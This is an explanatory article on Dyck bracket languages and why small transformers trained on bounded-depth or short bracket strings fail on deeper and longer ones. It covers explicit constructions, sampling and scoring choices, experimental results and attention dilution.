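# Why transformers trained on nested brackets fail on deeper and longer strings

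## Bracket languages and how a transformer can match brackets

A Dyck language is a set of bracket strings in which every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type and the pairs nest without crossing. The string `([{}])` qualifies, but `([)]` does not. Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved in 1959 that one can obtain any context-free language from a Dyck language by intersecting it with a regular language and rewriting symbols (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021, *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*). Researchers therefore use brackets as a simple stand-in for nested clauses in a sentence or nested blocks in a program.

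The transformer, the neural network architecture behind current large language models, has no built-in stack on which to store open brackets. Small transformers trained on bracket strings of limited depth often match brackets almost perfectly in new strings of the same kind, but make errors when the strings get deeper or longer. Depth generalization means correct behaviour on strings nested more deeply than any in training, and length generalization means the same for strings longer than any in training. There are three competing explanations for the failures: averaging over many tokens weakens the signal that carries depth, the network's encoding of positions does not carry over to new positions, or the network has learned only the depths in its training data.

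### Depth, stack top and legal next tokens

Dyck-(k, D) is the language of correctly nested strings with k bracket types and nesting depth at most D. Dyck-k is the same language with no limit on depth. The nesting depth at a position is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets up to and including that position.

The standard way to check such a string uses a stack. Each opening bracket goes on top of the stack, and each closing bracket removes the top one, which must be of the same type. The top of the stack is the most recent unclosed opening bracket, and the height of the stack is the nesting depth. For `([{}])`, with a start symbol (the BOS token) in front and a depth bound of D = 3, the steps are as follows.

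| Token read | Nesting depth | Stack top | Legal next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0 | none | any opening bracket, or end of string |
| `(` | 1 | `(` | any opening bracket, or `)` |
| `[` | 2 | `[` | any opening bracket, or `]` |
| `{` | 3 | `{` | `}` only |
| `}` | 2 | `[` | any opening bracket, or `]` |
| `]` | 1 | `(` | any opening bracket, or `)` |
| `)` | 0 | none | any opening bracket, or end of string |

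At depth zero, no closing bracket is legal. Between depth zero and the maximum depth D, every opening bracket is legal, along with the one closing bracket that matches the most recent unclosed opening bracket. At depth D, only that closing bracket is legal.

Most work on these languages trains a network by next-token prediction, where the network reads a prefix and outputs a probability for each possible next token. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the next token is an opening bracket with a fixed probability q unless the depth is at one of its two limits. Scoring the type of a closing bracket is informative because the prefix determines it, whereas the type of an opening bracket is random and no network can predict it. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) instead trained networks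 to output the full set of legal next tokens, and counted a string as correct only if the network got that set right at every position.

At each step, the network needs the current depth and the type of the most recent unclosed bracket (the top of the stack). The depth determines whether it may open another bracket and whether there is one to close, and the type determines which closing bracket fits. With a single bracket type (k = 1), the depth alone is enough.

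### The parts of a transformer that matter here

*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects the standard definitions. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (a small feed-forward network), which works on each position separately. Both steps usually add their result to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so later layers can still use the results of earlier ones.

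An attention head computes three vectors at every position, all by linear maps: a query, a key and a value. The score of position j for position i is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by a constant. Softmax turns the scores into weights:

weight on j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all visible positions

The head outputs the average of the value vectors, weighted by these weights. In causal attention, which next-token predictors use, position i can attend only to positions up to i.

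Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so an attention head averages values instead of adding them. If ten tokens each carry the value 1, the head outputs 1, not 10. Theoretical work often uses two extreme patterns. In uniform attention, all scores are equal and each of the i visible positions gets weight 1/i. In hard attention, the position with the highest score gets all the weight. Softmax can only approximate hard attention, because every visible position keeps some weight. Yang and colleagues quote a bound on the total difference between the softmax and hard-attention weights, which is at most 2n·exp(−γ) when the highest of n scores exceeds every other by at least γ. Longer inputs therefore need a larger gap between scores to approximate hard attention equally well.

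The MLP applies a linear map, then ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then another linear map. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. Its output therefore stays the same if the input vector is multiplied by a positive number, apart from the effect of a small constant that implementations add to the denominator for numerical stability.

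Attention scores and MLPs do not depend on word order on their own. A positional encoding adds this information, for instance as sine and cosine waves of the position, a learned vector for each position, or the single number i/n for position i in a string of length n. A NoPE network has no positional encoding, although the causal mask still provides some positional information.

The BOS token is a fixed token placed before the string. If a head attends uniformly and gives BOS the value 1 and every other token the value 0, it outputs 1/i, where i is the current position. BOS can also represent an empty stack. In the networks that Ebrahimi and colleagues trained, closing brackets that completed the string attended to BOS.

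### The two-layer network

Yao and colleagues gave explicit weights for a two-layer transformer that generates Dyck-(k, D). Here, "generates" means that, for some threshold ε > 0, the language consists of exactly the strings in which every token gets probability at least ε.

Each token starts with its bracket type, an openness bit (1 for opening, 0 for closing), its position i/n, and two blank slots for depth. The BOS token has openness 1, like an opening bracket.

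The first layer measures depth. One head attends uniformly to the current and all earlier tokens, with value +1 for an opening token and −1 for a closing one. Its output is the number of openings minus the number of closings, divided by i. The BOS token counts as an opening, so the numerator, written c below, is the nesting depth plus one. The extra one is the same at every position and causes no problems.

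This average alone does not determine depth. On `([{}])`, the head outputs 1 at the BOS token and at each of the three opening brackets, because a prefix made only of openings always averages to 1, so four different depths give the same number. Recovering the count also requires 1/i, which the construction assumes is available from an extra head or positional feature. Even with the count, a problem would remain because attention compares by dot product, and multiplying one count by several others gives the largest product for the largest count, not for the equal one.

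The MLP of the first layer solves both problems with layer normalization. A linear map blanks the other entries and writes four numbers:

−c/i, −(D + 2 − c)/i, c/i, (D + 2 − c)/i

They sum to zero, so subtracting the mean changes nothing, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the common factor 1/i. ReLU then removes the two negative copies. Up to a constant, what remains is a point on a quarter circle,

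(cos θ, sin θ), with θ = arctan( c / (D + 2 − c) ).

The depth code is the internal vector the network uses to represent a given depth. For D = 3, the codes for counts 1 to 4 have angles of about 14, 34, 56 and 76 degrees. The dot product of two positions' codes is exactly 1 when their depths are equal, and Yao and colleagues show that it stays below 1 − 1/(10D²) when they differ.

The second layer finds the stack top. It rests on a simple fact: the stack top is the latest opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth. Since the stack top appeared, the depth has never fallen below its present value, and a later opening bracket at exactly this depth would have had to start from one level lower. Position i therefore scores position j by

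20D² × (code of i · code of j) + j/n + 2 × (openness of j).

The large factor makes equal depth outweigh everything else, the openness term raises the score of opening tokens above that of closing ones, and the small term j/n breaks ties in favour of the most recent token.

In the example, `}` is at position 5, and n = 8, counting the BOS token and an end token. The bracket `[` at position 3 has the same depth as `}` and is open, so it scores 180 + 0.375 + 2 = 182.375. The token `}` is closed and scores 180.625. The bracket `{`, one level deeper, scores about 172, and `(` scores about 168. The head selects `[`, so the network can identify `]` as the legal closing bracket. The same calculation at every position gives the following run.

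| Position i | Token | Count c | Average c/i | Angle of depth code | Token selected in layer two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BOS | 1 | 1.00 | 14° | BOS |
| 2 | `(` | 2 | 1.00 | 34° | `(` |
| 3 | `[` | 3 | 1.00 | 56° | `[` |
| 4 | `{` | 4 | 1.00 | 76° | `{` |
| 5 | `}` | 3 | 0.60 | 56° | `[` |
| 6 | `]` | 2 | 0.33 | 34° | `(` |
| 7 | `)` | 1 | 0.14 | 14° | BOS |

The selected tokens match the stack tops in the earlier table, with the BOS token in place of "none". The last MLP allows opening brackets if the depth is below D. It also allows the closing bracket that matches the selected one, or the end of the string if the head selected the BOS token.

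Other codes for depth would also work. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) restates the construction so that the MLP maps each depth to its own vector, orthogonal to all the others. Attention can distinguish these vectors more easily than neighbouring points on an arc, but each additional depth requires another dimension. Two layers seem to be close to the minimum. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer needs a width that grows linearly with input length to recognize bounded-depth strings with two bracket types.

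This shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Ebrahimi and colleagues had already seen second-layer attention focus on the last unmatched opening bracket in trained two-layer networks, and Yao and colleagues offer their construction as the explanation. But Wen and colleagues trained networks across many settings and found that accurate ones typically do not show this stack-like pattern.

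### The level-by-level network

Yao and colleagues' other construction uses D + 1 layers to cancel bracket pairs from the innermost outwards, without computing depth. Its basic task is recognition, which means deciding whether a whole string belongs to Dyck-(k, D).

Each position stores its bracket type, its openness bit, its position i/n, and two more bits, "matched" and "error", which both start at 0. In each of the first D layers, one hard-attention head finds the nearest unmatched token to the left and another finds the nearest one to the right. The left-hand head picks the earlier position j with the largest value of j/n minus the matched bit. Since j/n never exceeds 1, subtracting the bit ranks every matched token below all the unmatched ones.

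The MLP then compares each opening bracket with its right-hand neighbour and each closing bracket with its left-hand one. If one of the two is open and the other closed, the MLP sets the match bit when their types agree and the error bit when they disagree. If both are open or both closed, it leaves the position unchanged for the next layer. The final layer checks, at the last token, whether any position has an error or lacks a match.

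On `([{}])`, layer one cancels `{` and `}`, layer two cancels `[` and `]`, which are now neighbours, and layer three cancels the outer pair. Layer four accepts the string. On `([)]`, layer one records an error because `[` is next to `)`. Levels here are counted from the inside, whereas nesting depth is counted from the outside. For example, the final pair in `([{}])()` has depth 1 but cancels in layer one.

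Yang and colleagues give a version of this recipe for one bracket type and depth two, using an "active bit" that switches off once a bracket is matched. They then extend it to k types and D rounds. *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026) uses the same depth-two network as a test case for formal verification.

The right-hand search needs attention to later tokens, which a causal next-token predictor does not have. Yao and colleagues adapt the network to generation, with D layers, by appending a special token to the prefix and collecting the answer there, but positions inside the prefix still attend to tokens on both sides. The causal networks in most training experiments could not run this procedure unmodified, so the two-layer network is the more natural hypothesis about them.

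### What the constructions take for granted

Both networks receive the position as i/n. This value increases steadily from left to right, so a linear score can prefer the nearest candidate, and it stays between 0 and 1 at any length. However, n must be known before the string is complete, which is awkward for a network that generates one token at a time. In their own training runs, Yao and colleagues divided by a fixed 6,000 instead. The proofs don't cover a network whose encoding takes unfamiliar values at positions beyond the training range.

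The numbers inside the network must carry a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the string. Yao and colleagues prove that a hard-attention network whose precision grows more slowly than this cannot recognize even Dyck-(k, 2), where brackets nest at most two deep. Intuitively, a vector of fixed size with fewer bits cannot even give n positions distinct encodings. The requirement adds only roughly one bit each time the length doubles, but the network needs that precision to distinguish small differences. In the two-layer network, the averaged depth shrinks as the string grows, so layer normalization must magnify it increasingly.

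The two-layer network also relies on a less visible assumption, that attention is sharp. Yao and colleagues describe it as a soft-attention network, but the head that looks up the stack top uses hard attention. With the scores given above for the short example, ordinary softmax would give `[` about 85 per cent of the weight and `}` nearly all the rest. The problem is worse in longer strings. If a string starts `()[](`, the opening brackets all have depth 1, and neighbouring ones differ in score by only 2/n. At n = 1,000, softmax would weight them almost equally and return a blend of their types. According to a bound quoted by Yang and colleagues, the scores need a multiplier that grows at least about as fast as n log n for softmax to pick out one bracket cleanly. Yao and colleagues state a similar requirement, n log(nD), for softmax in the level-by-level network. Trained weights are fixed,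 so a multiplier that is large enough at the training lengths may be too small for longer strings.

In the level-by-level network, the depth bound D is the number of matching layers, so one extra level of nesting leaves the outermost pair uncancelled. Changing the weights of this procedure cannot fix this; it needs another layer. In the two-layer network, D appears in the weights, through the angle formula and the factor 20D². All the depth codes share one quarter circle, so with a larger D the lookup must distinguish codes that are closer together. Once the count c passes D + 2, the entry D + 2 − c turns negative, ReLU sets it to zero, and the code loses one of its two coordinates.

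The two-layer design can work without a bound on depth. Yang and colleagues describe a code, the layer-norm hash, that normalizes the vector (x, 1, −x, −1) to give every whole number x its own direction, with no maximum. The directions for larger numbers are closer together, so telling them apart again requires high precision and sharp attention. Yao and colleagues also extend their construction to unbounded depth, by replacing D with n in the angle formula and supplying n as an input. They add that such a network "may not be effectively learned in practice".

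## How deeper and longer strings are tested, and what the tests found

Experiments on depth and length generalization usually report the percentage of test strings or brackets that a trained network got right. That percentage depends on how the experimenters sampled the strings, separated training from test, and defined an error. Any of these choices can lower the score without changing what the network computes.

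### Drawing the strings

One of the two common kinds of sampler builds a string from left to right, opening or closing a bracket at each step. In the version that *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) uses for Dyck-(k, D), the sampler opens a bracket with probability 1/2. Otherwise it closes the current bracket or, at depth zero, ends the string. At depth D it has to close. Under these rules, on average, only one string in D + 1 reaches depth D, or about 9% when D = 10, unless the experimenters impose a minimum length. A higher probability of opening gives deeper strings, as Yu, Vu and Kuhn (2019) show for a similar sampler in *Learning the Dyck Language with Attention-based Seq2Seq Models*.

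The other kind is a random grammar. Ebrahimi and colleagues start from a symbol S and rewrite it until no S remains. Each S becomes a bracket pair with a new S inside with probability 1/2, two S symbols side by side with probability 1/4, or nothing with probability 1/4. These rules favour nesting. With one bracket type, the shortest derivation of `(())` takes three steps and has probability 1/16, while that of `()()` takes five steps and has probability 1/256. For long strings of equal length, the average maximum depth is about 1.4 times what it would be if every bracket pattern were equally likely. Two studies that use the same string lengths can therefore test different depths.

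Moderate changes to the grammar seem to matter little within the training lengths. In *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) trained models on strings generated with one set of rule probabilities, then tested them on strings from two other sets, one with more nesting and one with more branching. Transformer accuracy on Dyck-2 was 95.1 per cent with the original probabilities and 94.7 and 94.4 per cent with the others. The largest change was on Dyck-4, from 92.7 to 89.8 per cent.

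### Longer strings are usually deeper

Without a depth bound, the left-to-right sampler with equal probabilities makes every bracket pattern of a given length equally likely. Nicolaas de Bruijn, Donald Knuth and Stephen Rice worked out the average maximum depth of such strings in 1972. Prodinger (2008), in *The location of the first maximum in the first sojourn*, restates their result for N bracket pairs:

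average maximum depth ≈ √(πN) − 3/2

This formula is an approximation for large N. With three pairs there are five patterns, with maximum depths 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. Their true average is 2, but the formula gives 1.6. It gives 8.5 for 32 pairs and 26.9 for 256 pairs, so strings eight times as long are about three times as deep on average.

Suppose a network matches brackets perfectly up to depth 15 and fails beyond that. It would do well on strings of 32 pairs but fail on almost all strings of 256 pairs, because almost all of those nest deeper than 15. On a plot of accuracy against length, this would look like a failure of length generalization, and the plot would not show that depth was the cause.

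Experimenters can avoid this by fixing the depth bound and changing only the length. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) trains on 10,000 strings from Dyck-(30, 5) with at most 40 tokens and tests on strings from the same language with up to 2,560. A separate test scores a change in pattern, using strings in which a random run of opening brackets is followed by a single pair that opens and closes repeatedly. Fixing the depth bound still doesn't hold the mix of depths constant, because many short strings never reach depth 5, while nearly every random string of 2,560 tokens does.

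Tests of depth also end up testing length, because a string of maximum depth d needs at least 2d brackets. Deeper test strings are longer on average even if the experimenters keep the same length range, and their outer brackets are further from their partners. Yu and colleagues therefore record three quantities for each closing bracket they score: the number of brackets open at that point, the greatest depth reached between the bracket and its partner, and the distance between the two. The last two rise together because deeper nesting puts more brackets between the pair.

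### Separating training from test

The easiest test uses new strings from the training distribution. A harder one uses strings whose bracket patterns do not occur in training. A string's pattern is its sequence of openings and closings, ignoring bracket types, so `([])[]` and `{()}()` have the same pattern. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* samples 200,000 training strings from Dyck-(20, 10) and builds one test set of new strings whose patterns occur in training and another of strings whose patterns do not.

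This split also makes the two sets differ in length. Short patterns recur by chance, but 25 bracket pairs can form almost five trillion patterns, so a long random string nearly always has a new one. The longest string in the familiar-pattern set had 30 tokens, so the study divides the new-pattern strings at 32 tokens to compare old and new patterns at similar lengths. Its third test uses strings from Dyck-(20, 20) with a maximum depth of at least 10, and accuracy was roughly 75 per cent.

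To split strings by depth, experimenters also have to choose between the depth at the scored bracket and the maximum depth of the whole string. A string can reach depth 15 and return to depth 2 before the scored bracket. Sorting by depth at that bracket counts the string as shallow, so a supposedly shallow training set contains deep nesting. Yu and colleagues criticize an earlier study for this and sort by maximum depth instead. In their experiments, three of four recurrent networks then made more errors even where the scored bracket was shallow, apparently because the string had been too deep earlier and the network had not recovered. (Recurrent networks read one token at a time and carry a fixed-size memory forward.) The fourth network, which had an attention mechanism, did not show this effect.

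### What counts as an error

Bhattamishra and colleagues use the same whole-string score as Ebrahimi and colleagues, under which one wrong prediction makes the string wrong. Such a score falls with length even if nothing goes wrong in longer strings. Suppose a network is right at each position with probability 0.999 and its errors are independent. A string of 32 pairs plus a BOS token has 65 scored positions, and the chance that all are right is

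0.999^65 ≈ 0.94.

For 256 pairs there are 513 positions, and the chance is

0.999^513 ≈ 0.60.

The string score has dropped by a third, though the mechanism and its per-token accuracy haven't changed. Real errors tend to cluster, since one misread bracket can spoil several later predictions, and clustering makes the drop smaller for the same per-token accuracy. The calculation is still a useful baseline, because only a steeper fall shows that something gets worse as strings grow.

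Averaging over all positions has the opposite drawback, because a high average can hide poor performance on the brackets that require memory to predict. Right after an opening bracket, the only legal closing bracket is its partner, which a network can predict from the last token alone. Long-distance accuracy removes many of these easy cases by scoring only closing brackets at least 10 positions after their opening bracket. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports long-distance accuracy between 98.2 and 100 per cent for two-layer networks with one attention head per layer, tested on new strings from their training language, Dyck-(20, 10).

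These figures cannot be compared with whole-string scores. If a network has a 75 per cent chance of getting each long-distance bracket right, independently of the others, then in strings with ten such brackets it will get all ten right only about 6 per cent of the time.

Yu and colleagues show that whether a network appears to handle deeper strings can depend on how its output is scored. Their recurrent network with attention reads an unfinished string and writes all the closing brackets needed to complete it. They trained it on the shallowest third of the depth range and tested it up to about three times as deep. Performance stayed stable at the new depths when they scored only the first closing bracket, but collapsed soon after the training depth when they required the whole completion to be right. In one example, a network trained to depth 10 received a string with 20 open brackets. It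 wrote the first nine closing brackets correctly, then its attention jumped to the start of the input and it ended the string early. This network is not a transformer, so the result does not show how transformers fail. But standard next-token tests, which check only one token at a time, would have missed the problem.

### When the training language forbids the test string

Training on strings of bounded depth creates a problem that training on short strings does not. In Dyck-(k, D), no bracket opens when D brackets are already open, so any deeper test string contains a step that never occurs in training. A network that had learned Dyck-(k, D) perfectly would give that step probability zero.

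One can argue that an error on such a string is no failure. The training data contain no example of what should follow an opening bracket at depth D, because the training language doesn't allow one there. A network that kept matching brackets past that point would have the same training loss as one that output nonsense. The two-layer construction of Yao and colleagues, with D built into its weights, correctly solves the problem it was designed for. Valle and Reid (2026) make a related point about their own networks in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*: unless something else shapes the optimization, training doesn't favor a more robust solution than the training loss and the choice of checkpoint enforce.

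The opposite argument is that brackets stand in for recursive structure, and the rule for matching them does not depend on D. A programmer who has only seen code nested ten deep still knows how to close an eleventh bracket. On this view, a network that cannot do so has learned something narrower than matching, even though its training data included examples at every depth up to D.

How far each argument applies depends largely on the metric. Suppose the answer key comes from Dyck-k, with no depth bound, and the score requires the full set of legal next tokens. At depth D, the key lists opening brackets as legal, but a network that has correctly learned the bound leaves them out. Every deeper string then counts as wrong because the network followed its training data. *Interpretability Illusions* avoids this by testing only which type of closing bracket comes next, taking the one to which the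 network gives the highest probability. An error on this test shows that the network did not learn the general matching rule, but not that it missed anything the training strings determined.

Sampling without a depth bound also weakens the objection. A training set of short strings still has a maximum depth, since 50 tokens allow a depth of at most 25, but greater depths become gradually rarer instead of being cut off by a sampling rule. Labels that list the legal next tokens of Dyck-k can help in a similar way. They include opening brackets even at the greatest depth in the data, so the network at least learns that the string could go deeper.

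### The effect of a start symbol

Ebrahimi and colleagues sampled strings without limiting their nesting depth. They trained causal transformers on 32,000 strings of 2 to 50 tokens, validated them on strings of 52 to 74 tokens, and tested them on 10,000 strings divided between two length ranges, 76 to 100 tokens and 102 to 126 tokens. The transformers had two layers, four heads per layer and about 1.6 million parameters. The researchers trained one version with a start symbol before each string and one without. For comparison, they trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, with about the same number of parameters.

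All the networks scored above 98 per cent at both test lengths with one bracket type, but their scores differed sharply with more types. The table gives the percentage of test strings for which a network got every prediction right.

| Network | Dyck-2, 76–100 tokens | Dyck-2, 102–126 tokens | Dyck-4, 76–100 tokens | Dyck-4, 102–126 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no start symbol | 14.5 | about 0 | 42.9 | 9.1 |
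| Transformer, start symbol | 93.3 | 58.8 | 93.8 | 72.4 |
| LSTM, no start symbol | 88.3 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 60.2 |
| LSTM, start symbol | 87.0 | 70.9 | 76.7 | 55.9 |

Adding a start symbol took transformers from near-total failure to fairly good generalization, and slightly hurt the LSTMs. The transformer with the start symbol still got worse with length. Whole-string accuracy would fall on longer strings even if the error rate per position stayed constant, but it fell by more than that. If errors are independent, 93.3 per cent accuracy at 76–100 tokens implies at most 0.9 errors per thousand positions, and 58.8 per cent at 102–126 tokens implies at least 4.2, so the error rate per position rose more than fourfold over a small increase in length.

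Without the start symbol, most networks made their first error between positions 25 and 75, some of them within the training range. With it, most first errors came after position 80. Accuracy also fell with depth. On Dyck-2, it dropped from about 38 per cent at depth 10 to zero beyond depth 20 without the start symbol, and from about 94 per cent at depth 10 to about 72 per cent at depth 20 with it. But deep brackets occur mostly in long strings, and both length and depth increased between training and test, so these figures don't show how much of the drop was due to depth and how much to length.

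Ebrahimi and colleagues also checked whether attention followed the stack. They called a network compatible with a stack on a given string if, for every closing bracket they examined, at least one second-layer head attended most strongly to the new stack top. On Dyck-2, the network without a start symbol had almost no compatibility even at 40 to 50 tokens, where its accuracy was close to perfect, so it had evidently fitted the training strings in some other way. The network with a start symbol was fully compatible at training lengths and largely compatible beyond them. Its accuracy and compatibility correlated at about 0.9 or higher across lengths from 50 to 100. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures decline with length and any two declining quantities correlate.

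Adding bracket types made the task easier for transformers and harder for LSTMs. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to the sampler, which also includes strings with only one, two or three types in a Dyck-4 training set. They suggest that transformers benefit from this variety, but they did not test the explanation by removing those strings.

### Bounding the depth

Bhattamishra and colleagues separated the effect of length from that of depth. They trained networks on 10,000 strings of up to 50 tokens, first with no limit on depth and then with a maximum depth of 10 in both training and test. The transformers were causal, with one or two layers and up to four heads. Scores are again for whole strings, and each is an average over the five best of roughly 144 hyperparameter settings, so they reflect the performance of well-tuned networks.

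| Language and network | No bound, 2–50 tokens | No bound, 52–100 | Depth ≤ 10, 2–50 | Depth ≤ 10, 52–100 | Depth ≤ 10, 102–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2, LSTM | 99.5 | 75.1 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 96.0 |
| Dyck-2, transformer | 95.1 | 21.8 | 99.9 | 92.1 | 36.3 |
| Dyck-3, LSTM | 97.3 | 54.0 | 99.7 | 96.3 | 89.5 |
| Dyck-3, transformer | 87.7 | 26.2 | 90.1 | 48.9 | 6.4 |
| Dyck-4, LSTM | 97.8 | 50.7 | 99.9 | 95.1 | 87.0 |
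| Dyck-4, transformer | 92.7 | 36.6 | 94.4 | 49.3 | 5.6 |

LSTMs scored poorly on longer strings mainly because those strings were also deeper. With depth capped at 10, they keep at least 87 per cent accuracy at up to three times the training length. The cap also helps transformers, most clearly on Dyck-2 at 52–100 tokens, where accuracy rises from 21.8 to 92.1 per cent. But their accuracy collapses at 102–150 tokens even though no string is deeper than those in training, so length itself also affects these transformers. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar positional encodings might be responsible, although their hyperparameter search also included networks without positional encodings.

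The unbounded scores differ from those of Ebrahimi and colleagues, although both groups used the same grammar and scoring rule and trained on strings of up to 50 tokens. On longer Dyck-2 strings, one group reports 21.8 per cent and the other 93.3. The lower figure is closer to the 14.5 per cent for the network without a start symbol. But the studies also differ in network size, optimizer and amount of training data, so the start symbol may not account for the whole gap. One study's accuracy at a given length is therefore weak evidence about transformers in general.

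In a separate depth experiment, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on strings of 2 to 100 tokens with depths of up to 15. They kept the same length range for five further test sets, one for each depth from 16 to 20. Both networks' accuracy fell gradually with depth on Dyck-2, Dyck-3 and Dyck-4, and transformers did somewhat better than LSTMs.

The gradual fall in accuracy is also relevant to the forbidden-string problem. Every string of depth 16 has to open a bracket at depth 15. A network that had learned to treat that bracket as illegal would make an error there and, under this scoring rule, get no string of depth 16 right. Since accuracy did not drop to zero, the networks must have continued to predict opening brackets as legal at depth 15. This would be expected if the training labels followed the rules of Dyck-n without the depth bound.

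The depth tests went at most a third beyond the training range, while the longest strings in the length tests were three times as long as any in training, so these two experiments don't show that depth is easier for transformers than length. Some of the gradual decline may come from length, because a string of depth 20 needs at least 40 tokens and longer strings give more opportunities for an error.

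*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) found a similar pattern in transformers trained from scratch. With a depth bound of 4, they solved Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 at every size tested on strings from the training distribution, but generalized only to a limited extent to longer strings. Without a depth bound, they solved the two languages only up to size 64, even on strings from the training distribution.

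### Varying length and structure separately

Valle and Reid control both factors exactly by giving every string a set number of bracket pairs and a set structural value. Their networks have four layers and about one million parameters. Each network reads a complete Dyck-4 string and must write out part of it, rather than predict the next bracket. In the deepest-path task, the answer consists of the opening brackets leading to the most deeply nested pair, and the structural value is the depth. For `(([{}()]){()[][]})`, the answer is `(([(`, because two pairs are equally deep and the rightmost one is used. In the second task, the answer consists of the opening brackets of the largest group of neighbouring empty pairs, and the structural value is the size of the group. In the same string, that group is `()[][]`, so the answer is `([[`.

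In the first experiment, each network trained on a single combination of length and structural value. Valle and Reid then changed one or both. The table gives the average percentage of exactly correct answers over ten training runs.

| Task | Training pairs | Training value | Same length and value | New length only | New value only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest path | 32 | 16 | 99.8 | 34.9 | 0.0 |
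| Deepest path | 64 | 32 | 99.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Deepest path | 128 | 64 | 98.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Largest group | 32 | 8 | 99.7 | 62.6 | 0.0 |
| Largest group | 64 | 16 | 99.8 | 91.1 | 0.2 |
| Largest group | 128 | 32 | 99.7 | 50.1 | 0.0 |

The networks had ample capacity for the tasks, and some handled new lengths well, but practically none handled a new structural value. Valle and Reid conclude that generalizing over structure is harder than generalizing over length. But the design exaggerates the difference, because the structural value is also the number of brackets in the answer, while new lengths leave the size of the answer unchanged. A network trained only on depth 16 has only ever written answers of 16 brackets. If it has learned to stop after 16, it will be wrong at every other depth, however well it processes the input. The scores of zero could therefore come simply from a failure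 to adjust the length of the output.

The second experiment is more informative about nesting, because each network trained on strings of exactly 32 pairs that covered many structural values. Valle and Reid held back different parts of the range of values for testing. They also trained a second version of each network to write out intermediate steps before its answer. In the deepest-path task, each step deletes the shallowest remaining empty pair until only the path is left.

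| Values held back for testing | Deepest path, answer only | Deepest path, with steps | Largest group, answer only | Largest group, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.6 | 95.4 | 91.7 | 97.8 |
| Blocks | 94.6 | 98.7 | 76.9 | 97.3 |
| Every second value | 98.5 | 98.8 | 88.4 | 97.7 |
| Middle of the range | 80.5 | 98.0 | 85.8 | 97.1 |
| Highest values | 50.9 | 66.7 | 23.9 | 62.2 |
| Lowest values | 39.6 | 21.6 | 43.9 | 41.0 |

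Networks trained on depths on both sides of a gap could usually handle the depths within it. Beyond the training range, accuracy for the deepest path fell to about half, averaged over depths both just above the range and far above it. Neither version extrapolated very far. These scores are somewhat favourable, because Valle and Reid chose the learning settings and the stage of training by accuracy on another set of values the network had not trained on.

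Intermediate steps improved accuracy on the highest values in both tasks. This gain came from the content of the steps, since accuracy dropped steeply when training replaced that content with dots. In the deepest-path task, the steps reduced accuracy on the lowest values, because a shallow string has many branches to delete and so needs more steps than any training example.

Deep nesting can't easily explain the failure on the lowest values. Those strings, at 32 pairs, are shallower than every training string and no longer than the training strings, yet the networks that wrote only an answer got fewer than half of them right. Something about going outside the range of depths seen in training, in either direction, causes errors in this task.

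Valle and Reid also tried to rule out unfamiliar positions as the cause. During part of the training, they inserted gaps into the position numbers so that short samples covered the range of positions that longer ones would use. For the answer-only networks, this raised accuracy on the highest depths from 49.3 to 50.9 per cent, a difference well within the variation between training runs. But the gap always fell between the input and the answer, so the method gave these networks no practice with shifted positions inside the bracket string.

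A final variation trained one network on both tasks at once. Strings with the depths held back from the deepest-path task still appeared in training, but only with questions about the largest group. If the networks had failed because they could not represent very deep strings, this exposure should have helped. With the greatest depths held back, answer-only accuracy on the deepest path was 46.6 per cent, compared with 50.9 per cent for networks trained on that task alone. Valle and Reid take this to suggest that the difficulty lies in how a network implements the solution to each task, not only in how it represents the input.

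## The view that averaging weakens the signal

Averaging could directly explain why the transformers tested by Bhattamishra and colleagues did so much worse on longer strings, even with the depth capped at 10. Each token's share of a softmax head's average shrinks as the number of tokens grows, which researchers call dilution or attention dispersion. An LSTM can add to a running total instead of averaging, and the LSTMs in the same experiment performed much better on the longer strings.

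Dilution can interfere with both of the things a network must compute at each step, the nesting depth and the stack top. Depth depends on every bracket so far, so a head that measures it must spread its attention, and the difference between neighbouring depths then shrinks as the string gets longer. A head that looks up the stack top must concentrate its attention on a single token, which receives less weight as the number of other tokens grows. A change that fixes one of these computations may do nothing for the other, or make it worse.

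### The depth count

If we leave out the BOS token for now, a uniform head that scores opening brackets +1 and closing brackets −1, as in the two-layer network, outputs depth / i at position i. Each bracket changes the depth by one, so the depth is even after an even number of brackets and odd after an odd number. Two different depths that are possible at the same position therefore differ by at least 2, and the head's outputs for them differ by at least 2/i.

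| Position | Reading at depth 2 | Reading at depth 4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.0625 | 0.1250 | 0.0625 |
| 256 | 0.0078 | 0.0156 | 0.0078 |
| 1,024 | 0.0020 | 0.0039 | 0.0020 |

The main difficulty is that the MLP uses the same weights at every position, but the gap needs more amplification at later positions. To turn the gap into a difference of 1, the MLP has to multiply it by 16 at position 32 and by 128 at position 256. Training on short strings does not push the weights to amplify the gap more than those strings require. Rounding is a lesser problem, because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent much smaller differences than these.

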